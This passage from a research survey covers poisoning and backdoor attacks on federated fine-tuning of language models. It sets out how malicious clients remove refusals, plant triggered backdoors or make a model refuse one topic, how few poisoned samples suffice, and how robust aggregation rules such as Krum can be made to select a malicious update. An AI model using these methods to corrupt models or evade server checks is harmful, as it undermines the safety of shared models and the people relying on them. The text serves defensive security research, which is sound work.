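Tao and colleagues describe most fully how the damage depends on the share of malicious clients. They kept Ye's federation and training schedule but used rank 8 adapters and newer models. The table shows results for Llama3.1-8B, with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the malicious data. The second column is calculated from the random draw of three clients.

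| Malicious share | Rounds with a malicious majority | Rule (%) | MD-Judge (%) | RM | MT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90.77 | 75.77 | −1.55 | 2.72 |
| 20% | 7% | 60.77 | 20.77 | −3.70 | 3.18 |
| 30% | 18% | 51.73 | 14.81 | −3.97 | 3.18 |
| 40% | 33% | 43.27 | 7.31 | −4.47 | 3.28 |
| 50% | 50% | 45.77 | 7.69 | −4.33 | 3.34 |

The first two malicious clients lower the MD-Judge score by 55 points, and the next three together lower it by only 13 more. At a 20% share, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in just 7% of rounds, so the attack doesn't depend on having a majority. Their average weight in the aggregate is one fifth, yet the model loses almost three quarters of the safety score it has without the attack. A plausible reason is that a model's choice between refusing and complying with a given request is close to all-or-nothing, so a modest shift in the model's weights can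 change the choice for many requests at once.

The curve is less steep for Qwen2.5-7B, the other model they tested. The next table gives MD-Judge scores for both models, with BeaverTails as the malicious data throughout. The Qwen figures come from an appendix to the preprint.

| Malicious share | Llama3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama3.1-8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
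| 0% | 75.77 | 53.85 | 96.15 | 95.00 |
| 20% | 20.77 | 10.58 | 66.92 | 51.92 |
| 30% | 14.81 | 7.88 | 44.23 | 37.69 |
| 40% | 7.31 | 6.54 | 39.81 | 23.46 |
| 50% | 7.69 | 5.00 | 24.42 | 14.04 |

With LMSYS-Chat and two malicious clients, Qwen still answered two thirds of the harmful requests safely, compared with one fifth for Llama. Even when half the clients were malicious, Qwen scored higher than Llama did with two. A claim such as "20% malicious clients destroy safety" therefore applies to one model, and the choice of base model may affect safety about as much as adding or removing a few malicious clients.

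### Why utility tests miss the damage

The attacks barely affect MT-1 scores. In the LMSYS-Chat runs on Llama3.1-8B, MT-1 even rises with the malicious share, from 2.72 to 3.34. Qwen's score stays between 4.97 and 5.17. The clearest drop is with WildChat on Llama3.1-8B, where MT-1 falls from 4.17 to between 3.78 and 4.01, a small loss compared with the fall of more than 40 points in MD-Judge.

One reason is that MT-Bench asks ordinary questions, while the attack changes how the model treats harmful ones. Another is the quality of the attack data. In the usual attack on an image classifier, a malicious client labels cats as dogs, and accuracy on cats drops. Ye and colleagues point out that their attack data is fluent and correct, so the malicious client is in effect teaching the model to follow instructions well, but on harmful subjects. Clear and direct answers may well raise the helpfulness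 score if the honest data is mediocre training data, as an MT-1 of 2.72 suggests LMSYS-Chat was for this model.

Task accuracy is no better at revealing the attack. In the Phi-3.5 run of Li, Ngai and colleagues with three malicious clients, medical accuracy rose from 56.9% to 64.5% while AdvBench attack success rose from 1.3% to 83.5%. A hospital consortium that judged the model by its exam scores would conclude that training had gone well. Ye and colleagues added a coding test, HumanEval, to a run in which honest clients held half chat data and half code. The share of problems solved fell from 17.07% to 14.63%, a difference of four problems out of 164, which could easily be chance.

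The server can test the merged model on harmful requests, since it holds the model and lists such as AdvBench are public. Such a test would reveal all the attacks in these studies, but not which client was responsible. The score is harder to interpret. In Ye's experiments, an honest federation trained on WildChat scored 43.27 on MD-Judge, and an attacked federation trained on LMSYS-Chat scored 25.96. A server that has never seen a clean run with its own clients' data might not be able to tell whether a weak score came from an attack or from the data itself.

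### Do harmful and ordinary training pull the same way?

Ye and colleagues argue that the attack is hard to detect because honest and malicious clients share an objective. Both train the model to answer directly and in detail without refusing, though honest clients use ordinary requests and malicious clients use harmful ones. On this account, their updates look alike, so server rules that compare updates fail to tell them apart.

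As evidence, they ran a federation with five datasets, three honest and two malicious, and gave each to two clients. In round 100 they computed the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two updates point in the same direction, for every pair of clients. The malicious clients did not form a cluster. This is weaker support than it seems. If no clusters appeared at all, as the description suggests, the measure also failed to group honest clients that held the same dataset, so it may be poor at showing which data an update came from. The timing weakens the evidence further, because the learning rate declines over the rounds and should be close to its lowest at round 100, when updates are small.

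Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they plotted changes in the $B$ factors of the first layer, honest and malicious updates formed separate groups for both models. Their plot has its own weakness, because it relies partly on linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the direction in which the groups differ most and can make slight differences look large. A classifier they trained on the same features is stronger evidence, as it also recognized most malicious updates. Its precision declined in later rounds, so the two teams may partly be describing different stages of training.

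Both findings can be true. Suppose that an honest update is $c + s$ and a malicious one $c + h$, where $c$ is the shared push toward full, direct answers, $s$ is what only the honest data teaches and $h$ is what only the harmful data teaches. If the three parts are orthogonal, and $s$ and $h$ are each 0.3 times as long as $c$, the cosine similarity of the two updates is

$$\frac{|c|^2}{|c|^2 + 0.09\,|c|^2} \approx 0.92.$$

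The two updates are nearly parallel, so a rule that compares whole updates can hardly tell them apart, but a classifier that has learned where $h$ lies can distinguish them clearly. Averaging with a malicious share $p$ gives $c + ph + (1-p)s$, so the harmful part reaches the shared model in proportion to $p$, whether or not the server can detect it.

The clean models did not comply with most harmful requests. Clean Llama2-7B scored 82.88 on the keyword rule, and clean Qwen2.5-7B scored 96.15 on MD-Judge. If answering ordinary questions and complying with harmful ones moved the weights in the same direction, honest fine-tuning alone should have removed most refusals. Some of the honest examples contain refusals, so these runs do not isolate the effect of ordinary answers. Still, the part of the update that honest and malicious training share cannot be causing most of the damage. Ye's account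 reasonably explains why some comparisons between updates miss the attack, but not why the attack works.

### Separating the attack from ordinary fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model can compromise its safety even when nobody intends harm. An attacked model should therefore be compared with one from a clean federation trained in the same way. Comparing it with the model before training would also attribute to the attacker any weakening of refusals caused by ordinary fine-tuning.

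Ye et al. and Tao et al. both report such clean runs. Compared with these runs, the attack has a large effect, between 31 and 55 points on MD-Judge in the four pairings on Llama2-7B. But the attacked runs both add harmful data from three clients and remove the honest data, including refusals, that three clients would have contributed. Neither group reports a run in which those three clients hold harmless data without refusals, which would separate the two effects.

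Ye's coding experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect of missing refusals could be. When the ten honest clients held 500 chat examples each, the clean model scored 66.15 on MD-Judge. With code in place of half of those examples, it scored 42.12, still with no malicious clients. Adding three malicious clients then lowered the score to 7.50. The change in honest data therefore lowered the score by 24 points, and the attack lowered it by a further 35. The model was pretrained and had to learn its refusals from the clients, so a chat model might lose less.

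For chat models, the evidence comes from Li, Ngai and colleagues and is indirect. They ran federations with no malicious clients but show the results only as curves. They write that attack success rose as fine-tuning progressed, "especially in scenarios involving malicious clients", so it may also have risen somewhat without them. Their tests of robust aggregation rules provide a better control. On medical data with Phi-3.5, two of the rules blocked the attack. The resulting models learned the medical task almost as well as under plain averaging, with accuracies of 63.6% and 63.7% against 64.5%, and their AdvBench attack success was 1.0% and 0.0%. Fine-tuning on medical questions evidently did not weaken this model's refusals, so the attack caused nearly all of the 82-point rise under plain averaging.

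This result also counts against the strong form of the shared-direction explanation. If Ye's account were complete, training on medical questions should erode safety, because it teaches the model to answer directly and includes no refusals. However, the control covers only one model and one dataset. On mathematics data, the rule that kept attack success down to 3.0% also limited the accuracy gain to one point, so refusals might have survived there because the model changed so little.

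### Few clients, large malicious shares, short training

Nearly all these federations have ten or fifteen clients. The smallest malicious share is one client in fifteen, about 7%, and Tao and colleagues begin at 20%. Whether such shares are realistic depends on who takes part. One compromised hospital in a federation of ten is already 10%, but 20% of a federation of 10,000 phones is 2,000 devices, and an attacker who controls that many has probably beaten other safeguards already. The runs with 50 and 100 clients keep the malicious share at 30%, so they show that the attack works in larger federations but not that a handful of clients would be enough.

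The results don't show what happens when only 1% of clients are malicious. The damage rises steeply at the lowest shares tested, so extrapolating linearly from 20% down to zero would be a guess. There may be a threshold below which refusals from honest clients outweigh the attack, or a single persistent client may do harm in proportion to its weight. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* tests shares as low as 1%, but its malicious clients try to make the model refuse a topic, not to remove refusal.

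The simulated training runs are also short. In Ye's setup, a client takes part in about 30 rounds and performs about 300 steps in total. Li, Ngai and colleagues trained for 20 to 25 rounds on sampled subsets of their datasets and did not aim for convergence. They found that the damage persisted after the malicious clients left, but they tracked it for only a few rounds. A federation that ran for months, with honest clients whose data includes refusals, might recover, or it might accumulate more poison.

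The attack may look weaker than it is because the malicious clients do not enlarge their updates, disguise them or coordinate. In Ye's and Tao's experiments, every client also holds exactly 500 examples, so none tries reporting a larger dataset, which is an easy way to gain weight in the average. Other design features, such as Li, Ngai and colleagues' high learning rate and the participation of every malicious client in every round, could make the attack look stronger than it is.

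The models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and even the 2026 study uses models released in 2024. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B responded so differently to the same two malicious clients that the results can't be extrapolated to larger or newer models.

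## Simulated attacks that plant triggered or topic-specific behavior

A server can detect the loss of refusal by testing the merged model on harmful requests. A malicious client can also plant a narrower behavior, either a backdoor or a change in how the model treats one subject. A server that doesn't know the trigger or the subject will probably not test for either. The attacker's difficulty is that the narrow behavior has to survive averaging in round after round while the honest clients train on other things.

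### How a backdoor survives averaging

Averaging dilutes each malicious update, and honest training in later rounds may overwrite whatever got through. A toy model separates the two effects. Let $s$, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the link between trigger and output in the shared model. Suppose a malicious client's local training closes a fraction $c$ of the gap between $s$ and 1, an honest client's training wears away a fraction $d$ of the existing link, and malicious clients have weight $p$ in the average. After one round the strength is

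$$s' = s + pc\,(1-s) - (1-p)\,d\,s,$$

and over many rounds it settles at

$$s^* = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)\,d}.$$

If $d = 0$, the link eventually reaches full strength however small $p$ is, so dilution alone only slows the attack. With $d = 0$, $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, the link reaches half strength after about 14 rounds. Erosion by honest clients can keep the link below full strength. With the same $p$ and $c$, the strength settles at 0.85 if $d = 0.01$ and at 0.36 if $d = 0.1$. Once the malicious client leaves, the link halves every 69 rounds in the first case and every 7 rounds in the second. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attack success doesn't rise in proportion to any single strength. The distinction between slow learning and slow forgetting still explains several otherwise puzzling results.

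Honest clients' data rarely contains the trigger, so their training does little to directly correct the link between the trigger and the planted behavior. They weaken it mostly as a side effect of changing the same weights for other purposes.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced model replacement, in which a client enlarges its update enough to outweigh the honest ones. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, this attack needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while data poisoning needed 400. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) lists model replacement alongside distributed backdoor attacks, which divide a trigger among several clients. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, noted that federated backdoors often fade once the attacker stops, and doubled their durability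 by attacking parameters that change little during training. But in *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of federated backdoors, model replacement by 10% of clients kept attack success above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack ended. The two text models in that test, an LSTM and ALBERT, are far smaller than current language models.

### Poison in honest clients' data

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied backdoors in a federation with no malicious clients at all. An outsider plants poisoned examples in public or crowd-sourced data, and honest clients collect them and train as instructed. Zhao, Hu and Liu call a client with such data "affected" and write its update as

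$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{bd}} + \epsilon_k,$$

where $\Delta_k^{\text{task}}$ is what the clean data teaches, $\Delta_k^{\text{bd}}$ is the backdoor part, $\lambda$ is its effective weight and $\epsilon_k$ is noise. The argument is that the backdoor parts all point the same way, because the poisoned examples all teach the same link, so averaging adds them up.

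They measure the result with a backdoor signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the shared update's component along the backdoor direction divided by the squared length of the rest of the update. The model predicts that this ratio rises early in training, when the poisoned examples still produce large errors, peaks when the link is learned fastest, and then falls, because a learned example produces almost no further gradient. Their measurements followed that pattern. If it holds generally, an affected client's update looks most unusual early on and close to normal later, so the attack is harder to detect if the server starts inspecting late.

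The researchers estimate the backdoor direction by subtracting the average update of clean clients from that of affected clients. Computing the ratio therefore requires knowing which clients are affected, which a server doesn't know. The ratio is also undefined when every client is affected, the scenario the paper warns about most, because there are no clean clients to compare against. Zhao, Hu and Liu acknowledge that the ratio falls once more than half the clients are affected, and they attribute this to a worse reference group rather than a weaker backdoor.

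The attack results don't depend on the ratio. Ten clients fine-tuned Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B on question-answering data for 100 rounds with adapters of rank 4. The trigger was either an ordinary adverb or a set of rare letter strings. With 10% of the training data poisoned and spread across all clients, attack success was between 92.8% and 99.5% in all eight combinations of model, dataset and trigger. The adverb worked about as well as the rare strings, so a defense that looks for odd tokens could miss an effective trigger.

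Lower rates also worked. With 2% of every client's data poisoned, attack success passed 70%, and from 6% upward it stayed near 95%. When only some clients held poisoned data, at 10% of each affected client's dataset, attack success was below 1% with one affected client in ten and above 60% with four. These two cases poison 1% and 4% of all the data, so 4% concentrated in four clients did about as well as, or slightly worse than, 2% spread over ten. A plausible reason is that a client's model learns the link quickly from a few examples, and further examples in the same dataset add little to its update.

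*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found similar vulnerability on another question-answering dataset, WebQA, where poisoning 10% of each client's data gave attack success rates of 91% to 99.8%. In its runs, however, the backdoor only began to appear at about 2% and became pronounced near 10%. The two teams overlap but found different thresholds, so 2% is not a general threshold. *ProtegoFed* also tested GraCeFul, a filter designed for pooled data, by having each client run it alone. The filter caught only 47% to 79% of the poisoned samples, because each client had too few samples to separate the poisoned ones reliably.

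In the signal-aggregation paper's experiments, Krum, which favors updates close to their neighbors, and FreqFed, which compares updates by their frequency components, both kept attack success near zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected. Both failed when affected clients became the majority. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before aggregating, failed even when fewer than half were affected. These results support a narrower claim than the abstract's statement that existing defenses are "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat.

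An affected client in these experiments resembles a malicious client that poisons only a tenth of its data and does nothing else to attack the model. A malicious client could poison all of its data, so the result with one affected client in ten understates what a single attacker can do.

### Measuring with and without the trigger

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense based on the observation that malicious clients' updates resemble one another. For its undefended baselines, it reports attack success both with and without the trigger. All ten clients, up to four of them malicious, took part in each of 20 rounds. The malicious clients trained on poisoned data and slightly enlarged their updates. The table gives averages over five kinds of backdoor, calculated from the paper's results for plain averaging of client updates.

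| Attacker's aim | Llama2-7B-Chat, with / without trigger (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, with / without (%) | Mistral-7B, with / without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 68 / 1 | 34 / 5 | 24 / 0 |
| Refusal | 61 / 0 | 56 / 0 | 32 / 1 |
| Answering harmful requests | 47 / 44 | 32 / 30 | 43 / 51 |

The first two rows show working but unreliable backdoors. For negative sentiment on Mistral, success ranged from 7% to 38% depending on the backdoor. The last row shows almost no backdoor effect. The models answered harmful requests about as often without the trigger as with it, and Mistral did so more often without it. Chen, Xu and colleagues explain that the desired behavior is a general willingness to comply, which can appear without a trigger once training has weakened refusal. The table doesn't include a federation without malicious clients, so it can't show how much of that weakening they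 caused.

In the paper's utility test, the model produced by plain averaging had a perplexity of about 256,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a usable language model would score far lower, so either the measurement or the model was faulty. The baselines are therefore decent evidence that a trigger can work after averaging, but poor evidence that it can hide in a model that otherwise works well.

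Chen, Xu and colleagues' own figures contradict their conclusion that heterogeneous data makes these attacks stronger. For negative sentiment on Llama, average triggered success was 55.9% under the strongest heterogeneity tested, against 66.2% when clients' data had the same distribution.

### Adapter rank and how long a backdoor lasts

Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025), in *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, studied how the rank of a LoRA adapter affects how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker stops. They tested image classifiers rather than language models, mainly a vision transformer with 85.9 million parameters, and used a Swin Transformer as a check. The server drew 10 of 100 clients per round. Five of the 100 clients were malicious and poisoned a quarter of their images with a small red patch, so about 1.25% of all the data was poisoned. The server limited the size of every update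 before averaging.

The 60% lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack for which attack success stays above 60%. In the first experiment, the malicious clients were active for 30 rounds, and lower ranks appeared safer. When the attack ended, success was 92% at rank 32, 87% at rank 8 and 83% at rank 2, and the differences grew afterward. For one adaptive attack, the lifespan was 400 rounds at rank 32 but only 90 at rank 8.

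Then they let the malicious clients stay for 200 rounds, and the order reversed. The table shows the basic attack on three image datasets.

| Fine-tuning method | Rounds to reach 95% attack success (EuroSat) | 60% lifespan, EuroSat | 60% lifespan, CIFAR-10 | 60% lifespan, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 29 | 330 | 90 | 365 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 30 | 767 | 200 | 699 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 32 | 960 | 203 | 887 |
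| LoRA, rank 2 | 53 | over 1,500 | 230 | 986 |

A low rank slows all learning, including the learning that would overwrite the backdoor. In the toy model, it lowers both $c$ and $d$. With a short attack, the link never gets far above the 60% line, so a little erosion takes it below. A long attack brings the link close to full strength despite the slower learning, and it then erodes slowly. In direct support of this explanation, Vuillod and colleagues found that late in training, the rank 2 model's parameters varied about 50 times less than those of the fully fine-tuned model.

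The effect of rank on lifespan varies widely. On CIFAR-10, rank 2 outlasted rank 32 by only 30 rounds, and the dataset mattered more than the rank. With two malicious clients instead of five, the EuroSat lifespans at ranks 32, 8 and 2 were nearly identical, at 577, 587 and 589 rounds. Small differences in success at the end of an attack also matter. In the fully fine-tuned model, extending the attack from 40 to 100 rounds raised final success only from 93.5% to 99.8% but more than tripled the lifespan.

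These results also match the question-answering results on spreading poison across clients. At rank 2, doubling the number of malicious clients cut the time to 95% success from 53 rounds to 31, while doubling the share of poisoned images per client did not shorten it (56 rounds). Vuillod and colleagues attribute this partly to the limit on update size, which prevents extra poison from producing a larger update.

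One proposed defense resets 1% of the adapter's parameters to their starting values every five rounds, so that the model keeps relearning its honest task. With a rank-2 adapter, the backdoor disappeared within a few hundred rounds, and accuracy fell by less than half a point.

The available evidence for language models fits slower learning of backdoors at low LoRA rank, but it does not test whether they are also forgotten more slowly. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that 25 poisoned examples gave 53% attack success at rank 8 but 100% at ranks 16 and 32, though one party trained the adapter alone, with no averaging. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) also reports that a lower rank made a backdoor harder to plant in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but there the attacker was the server, and the ranks were 512 and 1,024, far above normal practice. Vuillod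 and colleagues leave language models as an open question. Choosing a small rank to keep backdoors out of a federation might therefore be a mistake if a malicious client can stay for long.

### A model that refuses one topic

In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, malicious clients teach the shared model to decline ordinary questions about a chosen subject, without needing a secret trigger. The four targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. For men and the Democratic Party, the malicious data also includes the same questions about another group or party, with answers, so that the model learns to refuse based on the subject.

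Ten clients fine-tuned Llama2-7B for 30 rounds, and every client sent an update each round. Each honest client held 500 samples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and 3% of those samples were safety examples. This clean baseline had an MD-Judge score of 95 and a helpfulness score (MT-1) of 4.23. Without the safety examples, the MD-Judge score was 38.5 and helpfulness was practically the same.

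| Malicious share | Attack | Refusal on target (%) | Refusal on other topics (%) | MD-Judge (%) | MT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | not reported | not reported | 95 | 4.23 |
| 10%, average of four targets | data poisoning | 58.75 | under 10 | high | about 4.2 |
| 10%, average of four targets | model poisoning | 66.25 | under 10 | high | about 4.1–4.2 |
| 20%, Democratic Party only | data poisoning | 95 | 13 | 92.5 | 4.20 |
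| 20%, Democratic Party only | model poisoning | 98 | 2 | 90 | 4.18 |

In the model-poisoning runs, the malicious client changes its training objective to give more weight to refusals on the target. The 10% and 20% rows aren't fully comparable, because the 10% rows average over targets and the 20% rows cover a single target that may be easier. The paper also plots malicious-client shares down to 1%, which are impossible with ten clients, so those points should be treated with more caution than the rest.

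One malicious client in ten was enough to make the model refuse most questions about the attack's target. That client used its whole dataset, a tenth of the federation's data, for the attack. A single affected client in the signal-aggregation experiments had almost no effect, but it held a tenth as much poisoned data.

Safety scores don't penalize excessive refusal, so MD-Judge could not detect this harm. The researchers tested only harmful prompts, 100 from AdvBench and 100 from HarmBench, which a model should refuse. The drop from 95 to 92.5 amounts to five prompts, well within chance, but *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* attributes the slight decline at 20% to malicious clients displacing honest data.

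Comparing refusal rates on matched questions about different groups does reveal the harm. With data poisoning at a 10% share, the gap between the target and comparable groups was about 49 points. The server's operator could run this comparison for groups they thought to check, such as political parties, sexes and ethnicities, but would be less likely to check gamers.

The paper also offers an explanation of why refusal is easy to plant. Suppose the model already gives some kind of answer with probability $q$, and the attacker wants to raise that to $\alpha$. The smallest change in the model's output distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

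$$D(\alpha\,\|\,q) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}.$$

If a model refuses an ordinary question 1% of the time, raising that rate to 90% requires a KL divergence of about 3.8 nats from the original model. Raising the rate of a particular false answer from one in a million to 90% requires about 12.1 nats, plus an extra term if the attacker also wants to change the wording. Refusal requires a smaller change because a model that has learned to refuse already has the response the attacker needs.

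The formal version is slightly too strong because it treats two conditions as each sufficient for refusal to require a smaller change than the alternative answer. The second condition, that the reshaping term is above zero, is not sufficient if the model was already likely to give the alternative answer. The argument also concerns the model's outputs, while the server receives weights. When the weights were measured with two malicious clients in ten, the refusal-poisoned updates were closer to the previous shared model than the honest updates were, while updates from clients trying to remove refusal were farther away. A defense that looks for unusually distant updates would therefore miss the refusal-poisoned ones.

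### How little poison central training needs

When one party trains a model on pooled data, backdoors need few poisoned examples. Lelle trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to classify prompts as attacks or harmless. Poisoning 25 examples, or 4.2% of the training set, brought attack success to 100% with clean accuracy near 95%, while poisoning 10 had almost no effect. The 7-billion-parameter version needed only about 15. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters during pretraining, which was 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success again depended on the number of poisoned samples, and the amount of clean data hardly mattered.

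Results from central training do not establish that a malicious client in a federation of any size needs only a few dozen examples. In central training, each poisoned example changes the model that everyone will use, whereas in a federation it changes one client's copy, which the server then averages with others. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must take a certain number of consecutive training steps on poisoned data to learn the behavior, and averaging reduces the effect of each client's steps. The signal-aggregation experiments also suggest that the distribution of poisoned examples among clients matters, not only their total number.

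In other ways, a malicious client has an advantage over someone who can only add data to a central training set. It trains on the same examples in every round that includes it, so 25 examples may have the effect of many more. It can also alter its update.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* tests both central and federated training, which gives a rough idea of how much averaging with honest clients weakens the attack. Llama2-7B refused the targeted topics 90.5% of the time on average after central training with 12% of the data poisoned, and 58.75% of the time after federated training with one client in ten malicious. The gap is not a clean measure of averaging, because central training made 100 passes over the data while federated training ran 30 rounds of 10 passes. Central poisoning also worked with much less poisoned data. Poisoning 2% of the data led to 68% refusal, and poisoning 0.2% led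 to 73% when the attacker narrowed the target to one context, such as a party's health policy. The federated experiments don't test such narrow targets.

Findings on backdoor persistence from centralized training don't transfer directly to federated training either. When the researchers further trained a centrally poisoned model on 1,000 samples about cricket, refusal on the target topics fell from around 90% to between 19% and 27% after 150 passes. Souly and colleagues also found that clean training slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had entered. Both tests are closer to one owner retraining a finished model than to a federation, where many clients with different data update the adapter at the same time. The missing experiment would plant a backdoor in a federated language model, remove the malicious clients, and follow the model for hundreds of rounds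 at several adapter ranks.

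## Comparative tests of older robust aggregation rules

Robust aggregation rules are the obvious first defense against these attacks because a server that receives each client's upload separately can use one in place of FedAvg without asking clients for anything new. The best-known rules date from 2017 to 2022, and their developers tested them mainly on small image and text classifiers. On language models, they have provided anything from no benefit to almost complete protection, depending on the model, the honest clients' data, the number of clients that upload in each round and the attacker's goal.

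### What each rule computes and assumes

The rules treat an upload as a single list of numbers. The simplest way to apply them to LoRA adapters is to join all the entries of $A$ and $B$ into one list. For Llama2-7B at rank 32, that list has 16,777,216 entries, according to Chen, Xu and colleagues.

Krum, from 2017, replaces the average with a single client's update. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbors, where $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ is the assumed number of malicious clients. It then uses the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum instead averages several of the updates with the lowest totals. Both assume that honest updates lie closer to one another than malicious updates lie to their own neighbors.

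The median and the trimmed mean, from 2018, handle each parameter separately. The median takes the middle of the clients' values, while the trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Both assume that most clients are honest, that honest values lie close together and that harmful values are extreme. If three of ten clients are malicious and all push a parameter far upward, the median still rises, but only from the fourth-lowest of the seven honest values to between the fifth and sixth.

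FoolsGold, also from 2018, compares the directions of the clients' accumulated updates and lowers the weight of clients whose directions are too similar. It is meant to stop a single attacker who controls many fake clients. The rule assumes that honest clients' data differ enough for their updates to differ too, and it cannot catch a malicious client that acts alone.

Residual, a 2019 rule, sorts the clients' values for each parameter, fits a line through them with a regression method that resists outliers, and lowers the weight of clients whose values lie far from the line. It assumes that honest values, unlike malicious ones, lie near the line.

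DnC, short for "divide and conquer", dates from 2021. The server takes a random subset of the parameters, finds the direction along which the uploads differ most, and discards the uploads that lie farthest out in that direction. It repeats this on other subsets and averages the uploads it never discarded. DnC depends on malicious clients causing the largest differences among the uploads, and the server has to guess the number of malicious clients in advance.

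In FLAME (2022), the server clusters client updates by direction and drops those outside the main cluster, shrinks oversized updates to the median size, and adds random noise to neutralize any remaining poison. The clustering step assumes that the honest majority's updates point in roughly the same direction.

Krum and FoolsGold therefore rest on opposite assumptions. Krum prefers clients that agree with one another, and FoolsGold lowers their weight.

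### A case in which Krum picks a malicious update

Suppose three of ten clients are malicious. The squared distance is 2.0 between any two honest updates, 0.2 between any two malicious updates, and 2.2 between an honest update and a malicious one. The server expects three malicious clients, so it counts 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 neighbors.

An honest client's five nearest neighbors are all honest, so its score is 5 × 2.0 = 10.0. A malicious client's five nearest neighbors are the other two malicious clients and three honest ones, so its score is 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 2.2 = 7.0. Krum picks the update with the lowest score, so a malicious client's update becomes the next shared model, undiluted by honest updates. Under FedAvg, the three malicious clients would have had 30% of the weight. If Multi-Krum averaged the seven best-scoring updates, it would keep all three malicious ones and four honest ones, raising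 the malicious weight to 43%.

The malicious updates win because they agree with one another, even though they lie slightly farther from the honest center than the honest updates do. To see how much room this gives an attacker, let $h$ be the squared distance of each honest update from the honest center, $m$ the squared distance of each malicious update from the malicious center, and $g$ the squared distance between the two centers. If the individual deviations are at right angles to one another and to the line between the centers, an honest client scores $10h$ and a malicious one scores $3h + 7m + 3g$. Krum picks a malicious update whenever

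$$g < \tfrac{7}{3}\,(h - m).$$

The example has $h = 1$, $m = 0.1$ and $g = 1.1$, while the limit is 2.1. The limit rises with $h$, so when honest clients' data is more heterogeneous, a tight malicious group can pull the model farther before Krum rejects the group.

A lone malicious client has no close neighbors, so it would score 5 × 2.2 = 11.0 against 10.0 for the honest clients, and Krum would reject it. Malicious clients may form a tight group without coordinating if they train on the same kind of harmful data. FoolsGold would lower the weight of such a group, provided the honest clients' updates didn't also look alike.

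### Removing refusal with three uploads per round

The two largest comparisons use Ye and colleagues' setup, in which the server draws three of ten clients per round. Three uploads are too few for Krum's guarantee, which requires at least five to tolerate one malicious client. If the server expects one malicious client among the three, Krum's formula gives 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbors, so any implementation has to depart from the original rule. With three uploads, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is the same as the median.

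Sampling also limits what any majority-based rule could achieve. Suppose a rule always identified the larger group in a round and discarded the rest. With three malicious clients in ten, it would remove the malicious upload in the 52% of rounds with exactly one, but keep only malicious uploads in the 18% of rounds with two or three. The average malicious weight would fall only from 30% to about 18%, and a 20% malicious share already did most of the damage to Llama3.1-8B.

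Ye and colleagues tested six rules on Llama2-7B in 2024. In 2026, Tao and colleagues tested seven on Llama3.1-8B and four on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives MD-Judge safety rates (%) when three of ten clients trained on BeaverTails. The column headings name the honest clients' training data, and a dash means the study did not test that rule on that model.

| Rule | Llama2-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama2-7B, WildChat | Llama3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama3.1-8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
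|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no malicious clients | 66.15 | 43.27 | 75.77 | 53.85 | 96.15 | 95.00 |
| FedAvg | 25.96 | 12.31 | 14.81 | 7.88 | 44.23 | 37.69 |
| Krum | 27.88 | 9.42 | – | – | – | – |
| Multi-Krum | – | – | 20.58 | 4.42 | 59.04 | 60.96 |
| Median | 23.85 | 10.58 | – | – | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35 | 14.04 | 11.35 | 5.96 | 43.46 | 43.65 |
| FoolsGold | 25.00 | 10.96 | 18.08 | 7.69 | 60.96 | 57.88 |
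| Residual | 23.65 | 10.77 | 12.12 | 7.31 | 45.00 | 41.15 |
| DnC | 25.38 | 7.12 | 16.92 | 6.35 | – | – |
| FLAME | – | – | 18.46 | 5.96 | – | – |

The rules made almost no difference on Llama2-7B. Across Ye's four pairings of honest and malicious data, the six rules beat plain averaging on MD-Judge in 13 comparisons and lost in 11, about what chance would give. The paper's abstract puts the largest improvement at 4 points, but its tables contain larger ones. With the synthetic attack data, Krum raised the MD-Judge score from 11.35 to 16.73 when the honest data was LMSYS-Chat, and DnC raised the keyword score from 30.58 to 45.58 when it was WildChat. Both scores were still far below the clean model's, which were 66.15 and 79.04 respectively.

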